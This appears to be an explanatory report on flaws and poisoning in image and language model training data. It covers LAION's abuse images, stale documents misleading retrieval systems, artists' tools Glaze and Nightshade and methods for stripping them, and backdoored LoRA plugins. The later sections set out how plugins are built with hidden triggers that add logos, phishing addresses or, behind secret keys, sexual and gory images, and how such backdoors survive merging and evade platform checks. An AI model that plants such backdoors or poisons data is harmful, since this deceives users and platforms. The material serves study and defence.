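A crawler collects whatever is on the web, so developers rely on automatic filters to remove illegal material. LAION-5B, a dataset compiled by the non-profit organisation LAION and used to train Stable Diffusion, consisted of 5.8 billion web addresses of pictures with their captions. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), a Stanford Internet Observatory report, identified 1,008 addresses that led to known or likely images of child sexual abuse. That is about one address in six million, and LAION's filters had missed them all. LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024.

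Child-protection organisations gave LAION about 16 million hashes of known abuse images and their addresses. LAION (2024) explains that it compared these with the hashes of its own entries and removed 2,236 matches, without anyone having to open a picture. Many of the matched links were probably dead by then. The comparison was possible because LAION had hashed the whole dataset in early 2023, after Carlini and colleagues warned about expired domains. LAION also removed about 65 million entries that had a very high automatic "unsafe" score and suspicious words in the text, which is about 29,000 entries for every hash match. Hash matching is precise but finds only known files, so removing new ones requires a broad filter that also discards a great deal of harmless material.

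Cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on it. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, an old version of Stable Diffusion that Stanford's researchers had named as the most popular model for explicit imagery stayed on the sharing site Hugging Face until the company Runway removed it the week the cleaned dataset was released. Thiel praised LAION's work but called for other "tainted models" to be withdrawn.

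Licensed material can also differ from what a buyer expects. Adobe promoted its image generator Firefly as "commercially safe" because it had learned mainly from Adobe Stock, its library of licensed pictures. Bloomberg Government's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* (2024) revealed that the training set also included pictures made by competing generators. These came from Adobe Stock, where contributors can upload AI-made work, and The Decoder puts them at about 5% of the training images. A contributor's licence covers the uploaded picture but doesn't show what the competing generator learned from, which in Midjourney's case was pictures from across the web.

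Adobe replied that moderators check every upload for copyrighted content, trademarks and logos. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet, quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024), thought the AI pictures probably didn't make Firefly less commercially safe but did undermine its claim to be different from its rivals. Nobody has shown that the pictures harmed Firefly's output. The case matters more for what customers can conclude from the word "licensed", since Adobe didn't mention these pictures when it promoted Firefly.

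### Poor captions and repeated pictures

Wrong captions scattered through a dataset do little damage because each word still has many correct examples. A systematic mistake, such as the intern's misfiled bottle photographs, concentrates the errors on one word, as an attacker would.

Captions that are correct but lack detail cause a different problem. If a caption reads "summer campaign, final version", the model can't connect any word to the parasol in the picture. Segalis, Valevski and colleagues, in *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023), measured the effect by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on web pictures with either their original ALT text or detailed machine-written captions. With the detailed captions, a score for whether the requested objects appeared rose from 78.9 to 84.3, and one for whether they were in the right positions rose from 57.6 to 62.4. Changing only the text produced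 these moderate gains. Very poor captions can do more harm, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment, where they led to the missing birds.

An image model is more likely to copy pictures that are repeated in its training data. Each time a picture recurs, training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error on that exact picture, until the model may be able to reproduce it. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues took the captions of 350,000 of the most repeated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each. An automatic search found near-exact copies of 94 training pictures, most of which had appeared at least 100 times in the data. That is a tiny fraction even of the most repeated pictures, but one copy of a protected photograph in an advertisement could be enough for a lawsuit. Removing duplicates helps only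 partly. When the same team removed them from CIFAR-10, a small dataset often used in research, the number of training pictures they could recover fell from 1,280 to 986.

Captions affect copying too. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), Somepalli, Singla and colleagues found that copying was common in models trained with captions and often absent in models trained on pictures alone. A distinctive caption can prompt a model to reproduce the particular picture it was paired with, and varying the captions during training reduced the copying. A studio archive can easily combine near-duplicate pictures with distinctive captions, as when 60 nearly identical shots of a perfume bottle all have the same product code as their caption. Keeping a few of the shots and describing each one properly would reduce the risk of copying and make the model better at following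 prompts.

### Out-of-date documents

A store of brand documents can supply outdated information if nobody maintains it. For example, a client might change a paint's formula, and someone might upload the new product sheet without removing the old one. Both sheets then match a question about the paint equally well, so the retriever may select either or both.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how much damage a genuine but outdated document can do. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance had changed. They then took questions that a model had answered correctly without help and asked them again with a document containing the old guidance. In a test with about 50 questions per model, one such document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt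 also told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. A studio might well give its assistant that instruction so that copy follows the client's documents and not the model's general knowledge.

More knowledgeable models are not necessarily safer. One outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers. The models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so they could use documents well but were poor at recognising outdated ones. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark of outdated information in retrieval systems, found that an old document can be worse than no relevant document. Neither study tested product sheets or brand guides. A model is unlikely to know a small client's current formula, so it would have even less basis for rejecting an outdated product sheet.

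Putting a date on each document helps less than stating when its guidance stopped applying. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document and varied the current date, setting it either before or after the guidance changed. The models' answers changed little. When the prompt stated when the guidance had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the right answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. A label such as "Valid until 30 June, replaced by version 4" is therefore much more useful than "March 2025".

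The researchers also tried ranking search results partly by date, with one current and two outdated documents in each set. This reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It helped little when the dates were missing, and wrong dates could push the outdated documents to the top.

Amazon had a public incident of this kind in 2026. The company says an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, which contributed to one of several recent problems with its shopping site. It attributes the incident to user error and says its systems let the error spread further than it should have. Fortune (2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted this reference before staff met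 to discuss them. Amazon denies that AI-written code caused any of the outages. The two accounts differ on how much AI contributed overall, but Amazon itself reported the role of the outdated wiki.

### Telling a fault from an attack

Suppose the studio's assistant writes that a paint is safe for nurseries, and someone traces the claim to a superseded product sheet. An employee may have forgotten to delete the sheet, or a competitor with upload rights may have put it back. The file is genuine and identical in both cases, so examining it can't show which happened. The upload log might, if the studio keeps one that records who added the file and when. Even then, someone who uploaded the wrong version by mistake leaves the same entry as someone who did it on purpose.

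Some attacks leave evidence of intent in the data. A perturbation designed to mislead a captioner is unlikely to arise by accident, and a hidden instruction in white type is hard to explain innocently. But an alarm usually shows only that something has changed. A hash check, for example, rejects both a harmlessly resized picture and an attacker's replacement.

The studio can often start repairs without knowing the cause. It can remove the faulty file, restore the last good copy of the archive or model, and check what else came from the same source. It needs to investigate intent mainly to decide whether to train a careless employee or shut out a saboteur.

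Several precautions work against both accidental faults and deliberate poisoning. Keeping an untouched copy of the original photographs prevents rare subjects from vanishing over successive rounds of training, and lets the studio rebuild a poisoned archive. Searching for repeated content reduces copying and can expose a logo hidden in hundreds of pictures. Giving every document an owner and an expiry date removes old product sheets, and makes a planted one easier to notice if nobody will vouch for it.

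These measures depend on the quality of the data when they were first recorded. LAION's hashes could show that a picture hadn't changed since 2023, but they would have shown the same for the abuse images. The hashes couldn't identify those images until child-protection organisations supplied a list to compare them with. An expiry date has a similar weakness, because the person who uploads a false product sheet can also enter a date that makes it look current.

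## Does poisoning protect artists, or work as a protest?

Artists and protesters poison training data for three purposes, and a tool that serves one may be useless for the others. Artists use Glaze and Mist to stop others from imitating their style. Nightshade's developers want to make scraped pictures so troublesome that companies pay for licences instead. The organisers of Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, want to damage AI models in general.

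Artists turned to technical tools partly because copyright law protects particular works, not styles. The University of Cambridge notes that legal analysts made this point about Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, when ChatGPT users began producing pictures in its style in March 2025. Keeping work offline is rarely a good alternative. For *Glaze*, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all of them artists, and more than 95% of the artists posted their work online. About half of those who posted had cut back or expected to, and 55% of that group thought this would significantly affect their careers.

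### How Glaze disguises a style

To copy an artist's style, an imitator needs only about 20 of the artist's pictures. The imitator adds the artist's name to each caption and fine-tunes an open image model on the pictures, which takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. The model can then draw any subject in something close to that style. Glaze, a tool from the same University of Chicago laboratory as Nightshade, alters pictures before the artist posts them so that a model trained on them learns a different style.

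The software first picks a target style $T$ that is clearly unlike the artist's own, such as Van Gogh's for a realist. An image model redraws the artist's picture $x$ in that style, which gives $\Omega(x,T)$. Glaze then searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta),\,\Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta|<p$$

This calculation has the same form as Nightshade's, with $\Phi$ as the feature extractor and the restyled picture as the target. The original and the restyled picture show the same scene, so they differ almost entirely in style. Older tools for confusing face recognition failed to stop style imitation because they used much of the change they were allowed to make on the shapes and positions of objects. Glaze is in effect a clean-label poison aimed at one imitator's small training set.

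To test the tool, the team imitated historical painters and four living artists who had supplied unpublished work. Other artists compared the imitations with the originals and rated whether the protection had succeeded.

| Conditions | Artists who rated the protection successful |
|---|---|
| No Glaze | 4.6% |
| Glaze on every training picture | 93.3% |
| Imitator's model has a different feature extractor | over 90% |
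| Imitator adds noise or compression before training | over 87% |
| The same, with the generated pictures cleaned up afterwards | over 85% |
| Glaze on only a quarter of the training pictures | 87.2% |

These are the developers' own tests, and the judges counted an imitation as a failure if it was merely ugly.

The result in the last row is surprising because the unprotected pictures outnumber the glazed ones three to one. Shan and colleagues explain that an image model blends styles continuously, so even a partial shift spoils the likeness. But the protection depends on the share of glazed pictures in the training set, and the imitator chooses what goes into it. If an illustrator has 300 pictures online and has glazed the newest 75, someone who downloads 20 at random has less than a 1% chance of getting no glazed ones, but someone who takes only pictures posted before Glaze's release in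 March 2023 will avoid them all. To stop a careful imitator, the illustrator would have to glaze nearly everything, including old pictures that other people have already copied. The developers acknowledge that this makes established artists harder to protect.

Glaze also gives little protection to a style that the base model can already reproduce. The Glaze Project gives impressionism, Van Gogh and popular kinds of anime as examples.

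### Nightshade as a price on scraping

An artist who uses Nightshade helps to corrupt a general concept, such as "dragon", in models that train on enough poisoned pictures, but it doesn't hide the artist's own style. It had almost no effect in the outside test on LoRA plugins, which is close to what an imitator does. One illustrator's 100 poisoned dragons also achieve little if a dataset the size of LAION-Aesthetic requires about 6,000. If enough other artists supply the rest, those who took no part benefit just as much.

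Nightshade's developers present it as a response to companies that ignore artists' wishes. They call opt-out lists "unverifiable and unenforceable" because nobody can tell with confidence who has disregarded one (quoted in MediaNama, 2024). They want to attach "a small incremental price" to each picture that a company scrapes without permission, until licensing becomes a viable alternative (*New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines*, 2024). Ben Zhao, who worked on Nightshade with Shan and colleagues, compared it to putting hot sauce in your lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge.

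Whether this works depends on how much it costs developers. DiffPure, the slow purifier from the captioner experiments, took about 45 seconds per picture. If an hour on a graphics card costs $1, cleaning 800 million pictures would cost $10 million, or just over a cent each. A detector that checked ten pictures a second could check them all for about $22,000. The hourly price and the detector's speed are assumptions, but a developer is unlikely to pay for licences to avoid costs of this size.

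HubSpot's *Poisoning your enemies is generally frowned upon* argues in artists' favor that even poison that developers can detect works as a "do not scrape" flag, if skipping a poisoned picture takes less work than cleaning it. The picture would then stay out of the training set, as the artist wanted. This holds only while cleaning takes a lot of work.

### How researchers removed the protection

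Within a year of Glaze's release, researchers published IMPRESS, a first method for removing its protection. The Glaze team tested the IMPRESS code and reported in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) that the method had a limited effect except on the work of famous historical painters, whose styles the base model had already learned.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, found that simple, widely available techniques such as upscaling defeated all the protections they studied, and confirmed this with human judges. Glaze's developers had also tried upscaling, but on the imitator's finished pictures. Cleaning the protected pictures before training on them worked much better. Hönig and colleagues still got almost perfect imitations from pictures protected with the newer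 Glaze 2.0, and found the latest version of Mist no stronger than the old one. The Glaze Project then changed its software in version 2.1 to make it more resistant to this cleaning method.

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, took advantage of the fact that anyone can download the protection tools. They used the tools to make their own protected pictures and trained a network to recognise what the tools add. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how the stages fit together. For a picture $x$, the network reconstructs the likely perturbation $\hat{\delta}$. If the entropy of $\hat{\delta}$, a measure of how much information it contains, passes a threshold, the software flags the picture as protected. It then removes the protection by subtraction:

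$$x_{\text{clean}} = x - \hat{\delta}$$

LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and raised no false alarms on clean ones. At that rate, about one of the 6,000 poisoned dragons would get through. LightShed also weakens the argument that detectable poison works as a flag, because it detects the poison by reconstructing it and uses the same reconstruction to remove it. A developer who has detected the poison this way has little reason to throw the picture away. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations* attributes LightShed's success to the regular structure of existing perturbations and experiments with less regular ones. For now, the LightShed team releases its code only to researchers who request it, though a large company could presumably build something similar.

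Removing protection may no longer require special software. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) used general image-editing models to clean pictures protected by six schemes, including Mist but not Glaze or Nightshade. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist. A classifier put Van Gogh among its top three guesses for 1.3% of the resulting pictures. The figure was 74.6% when the open model FLUX had cleaned the paintings first, compared with 48.2% for INSIGHT, a method designed for the purpose. However, Van Gogh was the classifier's first guess only 4.1% of the time. The Glaze team's objection to IMPRESS also applies here, since the base model would have known Van Gogh's style before fine-tuning.

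A second experiment used photographs of cats in place of an artist's work. The researchers taught a model the concept from five pictures at a time, and 15 participants compared the results. They judged more than 80% of the images based on GPT-4o's cleaned pictures to be better images of cats than those based on unprotected pictures. LightShed did badly, even in a version that its developers had trained on Mist. But the participants saw no significant difference in quality between images based on unprotected pictures and images based on pictures with Mist still on them, so it isn't clear how much protection there was to remove. GPT-4o also redraws and improves the pictures it cleans, which is useful for cats but might erase the brushwork that an imitator wants to copy.

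The same team tried to build stronger protection by running one of its cleaning models while calculating the perturbation. When the team tried this with a scheme for protecting photographs of faces, the protection withstood cleaning in only 17% of 17 pictures. With SIREN, which marks pictures so that their owner can trace any model trained on them, tracing failed in every case after cleaning.

Some tools protect pictures against AI editing, in which a user asks for a changed version of a picture without training a model. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) reports that most edits of protected photographs and artworks still came out well and followed the prompt closely. It suggests that the added noise may even make a picture easier to edit by strengthening the prompt's influence. *PREEMPT* (2026), a benchmark of protection methods, seems to contradict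 this. On its similarity scale, where 1 means identical in content, edits of unprotected pictures averaged 0.73 and edits of protected ones between 0.27 and 0.47. The two results are compatible if protection makes edits resemble the original picture less but still lets them follow the prompt. Protection would then frustrate someone who wants to alter a particular portrait, but someone who just wants an attractive picture on the same theme might not notice it.

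### Is imperfect protection still useful?

Glaze's developers have never promised permanent protection. In its response to Hönig and colleagues, the Glaze Project described an ongoing battle in which artists will update their tools and glaze their pictures again. On whether this will be perfect, it said "Probably not." A perturbation that a determined attacker can defeat could still stop many other people.

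A company that downloads, resizes and trains on pictures without checking them would probably leave much of their protection in place. In *PREEMPT*'s tests, the ordinary processing that pictures undergo when people share them rarely removed it. It is less certain that the protection would still work. *DiE-VL* (2026) finds existing defences against editing ineffective when one picture has to withstand both this processing and a change of editing model, and an artist can't control either.

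Individual imitators are a different case because they look at their results. If an imitation comes out in the wrong style, they have a reason to look for the cause, and they may be able to fix it with an image editor they already use. Companies have engineers who can do the same. An expert quoted in AI Business' *The Insidious Way Artists Can Thwart AI Training on Their Art* considers the added cost of bypassing a defence to be the key question, and this cost has fallen quickly since 2023.

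The more serious difficulty is that a picture's perturbation can't change once someone has downloaded it, while removal methods keep improving. As Pleimling and colleagues point out, a defender has only one chance to protect a picture. Glazing a portfolio again replaces the copies on the artist's own site but not those in a stranger's folder or a company's dataset. Someone who saved an illustrator's glazed pictures in 2023, but couldn't use them at the time, could have cleaned them with the method published in 2024.

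Even so, a delay can be worthwhile, because it may have saved some commissions and because artists' styles change. In the survey by Shan and colleagues, more than 81% of artists said their style had changed over their career, and half of those were less worried about theft of their old style. Glazing a picture took only about seven minutes on an ordinary processor, and more than 92% of artists were willing to post the slightly altered result.

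Whether an artist should rely on Glaze depends on what they would do without it. An artist who has to post a portfolio loses little by using Glaze, and it may stop some imitators. Hönig and colleagues warn of a "false sense of security", which mainly endangers artists who would otherwise keep their work offline but post it because they believe it is safe.

### Poison Fountain's reach and effect

Poison Fountain asks website owners to hide links on their pages that lead crawlers to a stream of bad training data. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) cites a report by The Register that the data consist of computer code with logic errors and other bugs. On its website, the group calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says it wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Its campaign has nothing to do with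 copyright. The Register's only evidence that the members work for major US AI companies is the word of one unnamed source.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the sites that take part, or shown that the poisoned data has harmed a model. Large effects are unlikely, given what researchers know about poisoning. General damage depends on the share of poison in the training data. For a training set of 11 trillion tokens, a share of 0.1% is 11 billion tokens, or 11 million pages of 1,000 tokens each, after filtering. Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026), an essay by three Monash University academics, cites the finding that 250 documents can affect a model of any size, but those documents only planted a hidden trigger.

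The campaign also has the same weakness as Nightshade. It has to publish its links to recruit website owners, so AI companies can download the data too. They can then block the addresses or use the samples to train a filter, as the LightShed team did. Subtle bugs would be harder to filter than gibberish, and some bad code may well get through. But public code already contains many accidental bugs.

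Other groups have had smaller but visible successes. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community, r/poison, that gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026. Coordinated groups like this once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Wilkowski's *AI poisoning* (2026) describes a cat that wore a top hat and knew Cantonese, which Google's AI Overviews presented as real in February. These pranks show that an AI search tool can repeat nonsense from the web, but they are not evidence that anyone has damaged the model behind it. Neither prank is known to be the work of Poison Fountain.

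### Consent, damage and the law

The case for defensive poisoning starts from consent. An artist posts a picture for people to look at and has no obvious duty to make it suitable for training a commercial product. Opt-outs achieve nothing if companies can ignore them without consequences, and lawsuits take years. The Monash academics compare poisoning to the sabotage that workers have used in labour disputes. They argue that it may be justified as civil disobedience where the law permits serious injustice, and cite the philosopher John Rawls. But Rawls meant open acts by people who accept the legal consequences. Anonymous engineers who spread unmarked poison don't fit that description well, though an artist who announces that every picture on their site is poisoned comes closer.

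The main objection is that poisoning can harm people who did not take the artists' work. Hot sauce put in a lunch to deter theft burns only the thief, and Glaze similarly spoils the work of someone who is copying the artist. Nightshade, however, affects everyone who asks the poisoned model for a dragon, including people who paid for the service and know nothing of how it was trained. Deliberately faulty code could end up in the software of a hospital that has never scraped anything. The Monash academics concede that people trust AI systems too much, so poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* adds that specialised systems in medicine and banking often have narrower data and fewer checks than the big chatbots the protesters dislike.

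Open image models could suffer more than commercial ones because volunteers have less money for filtering. Some artists would not think this unfair. Shan and colleagues reported in 2023 that the large majority of imitators used Stable Diffusion, which is open. But researchers can also use an open model, as can studios that train only on their own archives, and poison in the base model reaches them too.

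Wilkowski makes a more practical criticism. He accepts that people can often manipulate AI models but doubts that doing so counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made content. Artists don't get paid even when an attack succeeds. Nightshade's developers aim to push companies towards buying licences, which could in principle solve this, but there is no public evidence that any company has bought one because of Nightshade.

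Critics quoted in Breen's *This Free Tool 'Poisons' AI Models* liken Nightshade to "illegal" hacking, but the law is less definite. According to the Monash academics, penalties may apply under American or British computer-misuse laws, and interfering with a model would probably breach its owner's terms of service. They also note that the EU's AI Act requires measures to prevent and detect poisoning.

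An artist who poisons their own website can naturally argue in their defence that they sent nothing to anyone and that the company took the file. A prosecutor or claimant would look at intent. Glaze is meant to protect the user's own style. Nightshade's developers say that their goal "is not to break models", although the tool works by corrupting them. Poison Fountain has announced in writing that it wants to cause damage, which would make intent much easier to prove. The artist's defence is weaker for an illustrator who uploads poisoned pictures to a stock library that pays contributors for training data, because they can hardly complain of scraping without consent and may be in breach of contract.

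## Can shared models, style plugins and workflow add-ons be trusted?

A designer who downloads a watercolour plugin takes two risks. The file's weights may make the studio's image model draw something nobody asked for, or the file may run a harmful program on the designer's computer. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a poisoned model has learned to misbehave when a trigger appears, rather than executing malicious code. A virus scan would therefore miss weights trained to add a hidden logo to images. Generating a few test pictures might reveal the logo, but not a program that copies saved passwords, because the pictures could still look normal.

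### How a LoRA plugin changes an image model

Fine-tuning a whole image model means adjusting all its weights, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 has about 860 million. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves these weights alone and adds a small correction to some of the model's layers. Each of those layers multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, a table of numbers with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. The plugin supplies two thin matrices, $B$ with $m$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ with $r$ rows and $n$ columns. In place of $W$, the model then uses

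$$W' = W + \alpha BA$$

The rank $r$ is small. The user sets the strength $\alpha$, usually between 0 (no effect) and 1.

A 1,280 by 1,280 layer has 1,638,400 weights. At rank 16, the two thin matrices together have 16 × (1,280 + 1,280) = 40,960, or 2.5% as many. Their product has the same dimensions as the original matrix, so a small file can change every weight in the layer, although only in a restricted pattern.

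Because the software adds the correction to the base model, people can use one plugin with several related base models, or merge two plugins into a new one and share it on sites such as Civitai and Liblib, a Chinese platform. Chen and colleagues cite a case study in which Civitai trained 868,069 plugins per month. Users choose among plugins by preview pictures, descriptions and ratings, and have no practical way to inspect what else one does.

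### Adverts and secret keys in a popular plugin

Chen and colleagues, who found almost no effect when they tested Nightshade on LoRA plugins, also designed an attack specifically for plugins. The attacker copies a popular plugin, preferably a paid one, hides something in the copy and gives it away. Unlike someone who plants logos in training pictures, this attacker doesn't need anyone else to train on their data.

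In an attack the researchers call concept hijacking, an ordinary word triggers the hidden behaviour. The attacker uses the original plugin to generate fewer than 20 clean pictures, then makes a second version of each with a logo or web address added and the chosen word in its caption. The attacker then trains a new plugin on both sets. It learns from the clean pictures to make the same predictions as the original plugin, which preserves the style, and from the altered ones to draw the logo or address when the word appears. The attack's success rate rose from under 30% with five training samples to nearly 100% with 15.

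The second attack, task injection, hides prohibited content behind a secret key, a password-like string that nobody would type by accident. Without using any pictures, software edits the plugin's cross-attention weights so that the model processes the key as it would a word for nudity or gore, and processes ordinary prompts as before. The edit took 17 seconds, compared with almost five minutes to train a clean plugin. An attacker could sell the key, and the plugin would seem like an ordinary style plugin to everyone else.

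The team poisoned copies of seven popular plugins, tried them with eight base models and generated more than 200,000 pictures. The table shows results on the base model used for training, with five plugins per row and 500 pictures per test. Automatic classifiers judged the pictures, and people rechecked the ones marked as failures.

| Trigger in the prompt | What the plugin adds | Success, lowest to highest | Average |
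|---|---|---|---|
| "Sportswear" | A Nike logo | 91–96% | 93% |
| "Sexy" | A web address, as a phishing lure | 86–98% | 93% |
| A secret key | Sexual images | 85–99% | 89% |
| Another secret key | Bloody images | 90–100% | 97% |

In the first two rows, the prompts also contained the plugin's own style word, as a normal user's would. Without that word, the web address appeared between 11% and 89% of the time, depending on the plugin. A Nike logo also appeared in 4% to 11% of sportswear pictures made with clean plugins, because the base model already links Nike with sportswear. On neutral prompts, the hidden content appeared at most 4% of the time.

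A simpler method, training a plugin in the usual way on 40 clean and ten poisoned pictures, succeeded only 0% to 1% of the time in the three scenarios the researchers report. A few poisoned pictures in a plugin maker's training set are therefore much less dangerous than a plugin maker who sets out to deceive.

### Surviving a new base model and a remix

A hidden behaviour could easily break when a user moves the plugin to another base model or changes its strength. Chen and colleagues handle both changes with one piece of algebra. Let $D = BA$ be the plugin's correction, and suppose that the base weights shift by $\delta$ and the strength by $s$. Then

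$$(W+\delta)+(\alpha+s)D = W+\alpha(D+e),\qquad e=\frac{\delta+sD}{\alpha}$$

so the user's changes have the same effect as a disturbance $e$ to the plugin itself. The attacker can therefore train the plugin to withstand the worst disturbance up to some size $\rho$:

$$\min_{D}\ \max_{\|e\|\le\rho}\ L\big(W+\alpha(D+e)\big)$$

Here $L$ is an error that rises if the attack fails or the plugin's normal style gets worse. Finding the exact worst case at every step would take too long, so the software moves the weights a short way in the direction that increases $L$ fastest and calculates the next training update from there. This favours plugins whose attack and style both still work after small changes to their weights.

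The method transferred well between related models. Plugins trained on one base model succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on three others at Civitai, and 83% to 100% on four others at Liblib. But all seven original plugins were made for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the tests don't show whether the attack would work on newer designs such as FLUX.

The strength setting had a larger effect. The attack's success rate with one plugin rose from near zero at a strength of 0.5 to over 90% at 1.0 in three of the four scenarios. A designer who uses such a plugin at half strength might never see the hidden content, although the attacker can compensate by doubling the weights in the uploaded file.

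Merging plugins can also weaken the attack. The researchers combined a poisoned oil-painting plugin with a clean one for drawing characters, and varied the weight of each.

| Weight, poisoned to clean | Web address, prompt with both style words | Web address, trigger word only | Sexual images, secret key only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0.66 | 98.6% | 82.8% | 88.0% |
| 1 : 1 | 97.0% | 76.0% | 80.4% |
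| 1 : 1.5 | 72.8% | 29.4% | 46.4% |

The web address therefore appeared most often when people used the merged plugin as its maker intended, with the style words in the prompt.

In another test, the team simulated a chain of users who each merge the plugin they receive with a new clean one and share the result. After five merges, the Nike logo and the web address still appeared in every triggered picture. The paper's summary claims the attack survives more than five merges, but the reported tests stop at five. The tests also used only equal weights, so they don't cover the unequal weighting that had weakened the attack most.

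Remixing makes a poisoned plugin hard to recall. If Civitai deleted the original, every merged copy would remain under other names, shared by users who didn't know they were spreading the poisoned plugin.

### Why the platforms' checks missed the plugins

Chen and colleagues uploaded poisoned plugins to Civitai and Liblib, set them to private and deleted them after the tests. They used the platforms' own online generators to make 100 pictures per setting. Neither site flagged a plugin, and the attacks succeeded 77% to 100% of the time. They tested only the logo and the phishing address on these sites, because generating sexual or bloody images would have broken the platforms' rules.

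According to the paper, the platforms moderate a plugin's preview pictures and text, and compare file hashes to catch people who repost someone else's work. The platforms don't examine the weights for hidden functions. The uploader chooses the previews, so an attacker can generate them without the trigger. Changing a plugin also changes its hash, so the comparison won't match it to the original.

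Moderators could generate their own test pictures, but this helps only if they happen to trigger the hidden behaviour. If the logo appears in 2% of pictures made from neutral prompts, someone who generates 20 pictures has a 67% chance of seeing none. A secret key is practically impossible to guess. Even moderators who try the right word may not recognise the tampering, since a Nike logo on sportswear looks like something the base model learned by itself.

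With two of the five samplers tested (procedures for turning noise into a picture), however, the logo appeared in 23% to 27% of pictures whose prompts contained no trigger. At that rate, anyone who generated 20 test pictures without the trigger would almost certainly see it.

The quality of the pictures gave users little reason to suspect the poisoned plugins. In a study with more than 1,200 responses, people rated how similar two pictures were in style from 0 to 10. Two pictures from the same clean plugin averaged 8.13. In the main Civitai comparison, pairs with one picture from a clean plugin and one from its poisoned copy averaged between 7.2 and 9.0. When evaluators chose the better picture, they picked the poisoned copy's 40% to 60% of the time.

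The researchers also tried two ways of finding poisoned plugins. A detector that examines the weights caught all 50 poisoned plugins in a test with attack targets it hadn't trained on, but even its best version wrongly flagged 22 of 50 clean ones. At that rate, it would flag roughly 380,000 clean plugins a month at Civitai. An automatic search for trigger words produced fragments of the hidden web address without finding the exact trigger. It took over 24 hours on one graphics card, so searching every new plugin this way would require about 29,000 cards running constantly.

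The experiments do not show how many people such an attack would reach. In a pilot, copies of popular plugins drew more than 100 downloads within 24 hours, but the researchers kept the poisoned plugins private, so no member of the public used them. The experiments therefore did not test whether user complaints or later rescans would have exposed a public plugin. Both platforms acknowledged the researchers' report but did not describe any plans to respond.

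The logo is the more immediate problem for the studio, because its designers might type "sportswear" in any brief for a clothing client but would never type the secret key. However, if the studio used the plugin in a public picture generator, a stranger who knew the key could produce sexual images under the studio's name.

### When opening a model file runs a program

Many older image models come in files that use pickle, the Python language's general format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can make Python call almost any function on the computer. In a legitimate model file, the functions create arrays of numbers. An attacker can substitute a function that runs a system command as soon as someone loads the file.

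Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face introduced, removes this danger by storing only arrays of numbers and a list describing them. The list comes first and gives each array's name, number type, dimensions and position. The loading program copies the numbers into memory without running any code from the file. But the format doesn't restrict what the numbers do, so a plugin with a hijacked word works just as well in safetensors as in pickle.

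A repository with safe weights can still contain harmful code, because some models come with their own Python files. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack contained entirely in this code. While the victim fine-tunes the model on private data, the code searches for random-looking secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and prepares the model to reveal them when a trigger appears. Training on the studio's own computer doesn't prevent this, because the attacker only has to query the finished model.

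Popularity is a poor guide to safety here as well. In May 2026, malware turned up in a top-trending repository on Hugging Face.

### Add-ons for ComfyUI

ComfyUI is a free program in which users build an image workflow by connecting boxes called nodes. One node might load a model, another take the prompt and a third save the picture. Anyone can write new nodes in Python. These custom nodes are designed to run code, normally with the same access to the computer as ComfyUI itself, and using a safer format for model weights doesn't change that.

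In June 2024, users discovered that a node named ComfyUI_LLMVISION stole passwords and other data from their browsers. The node also connected workflows to language models, as advertised. The malicious code was in altered copies of two well-known software libraries that the node installed, so someone who read only the node's own files could have missed it. The hackers who claimed responsibility presented themselves as opponents of AI art, but unlike artists who poison their own pictures, they attacked the people who used the tools.

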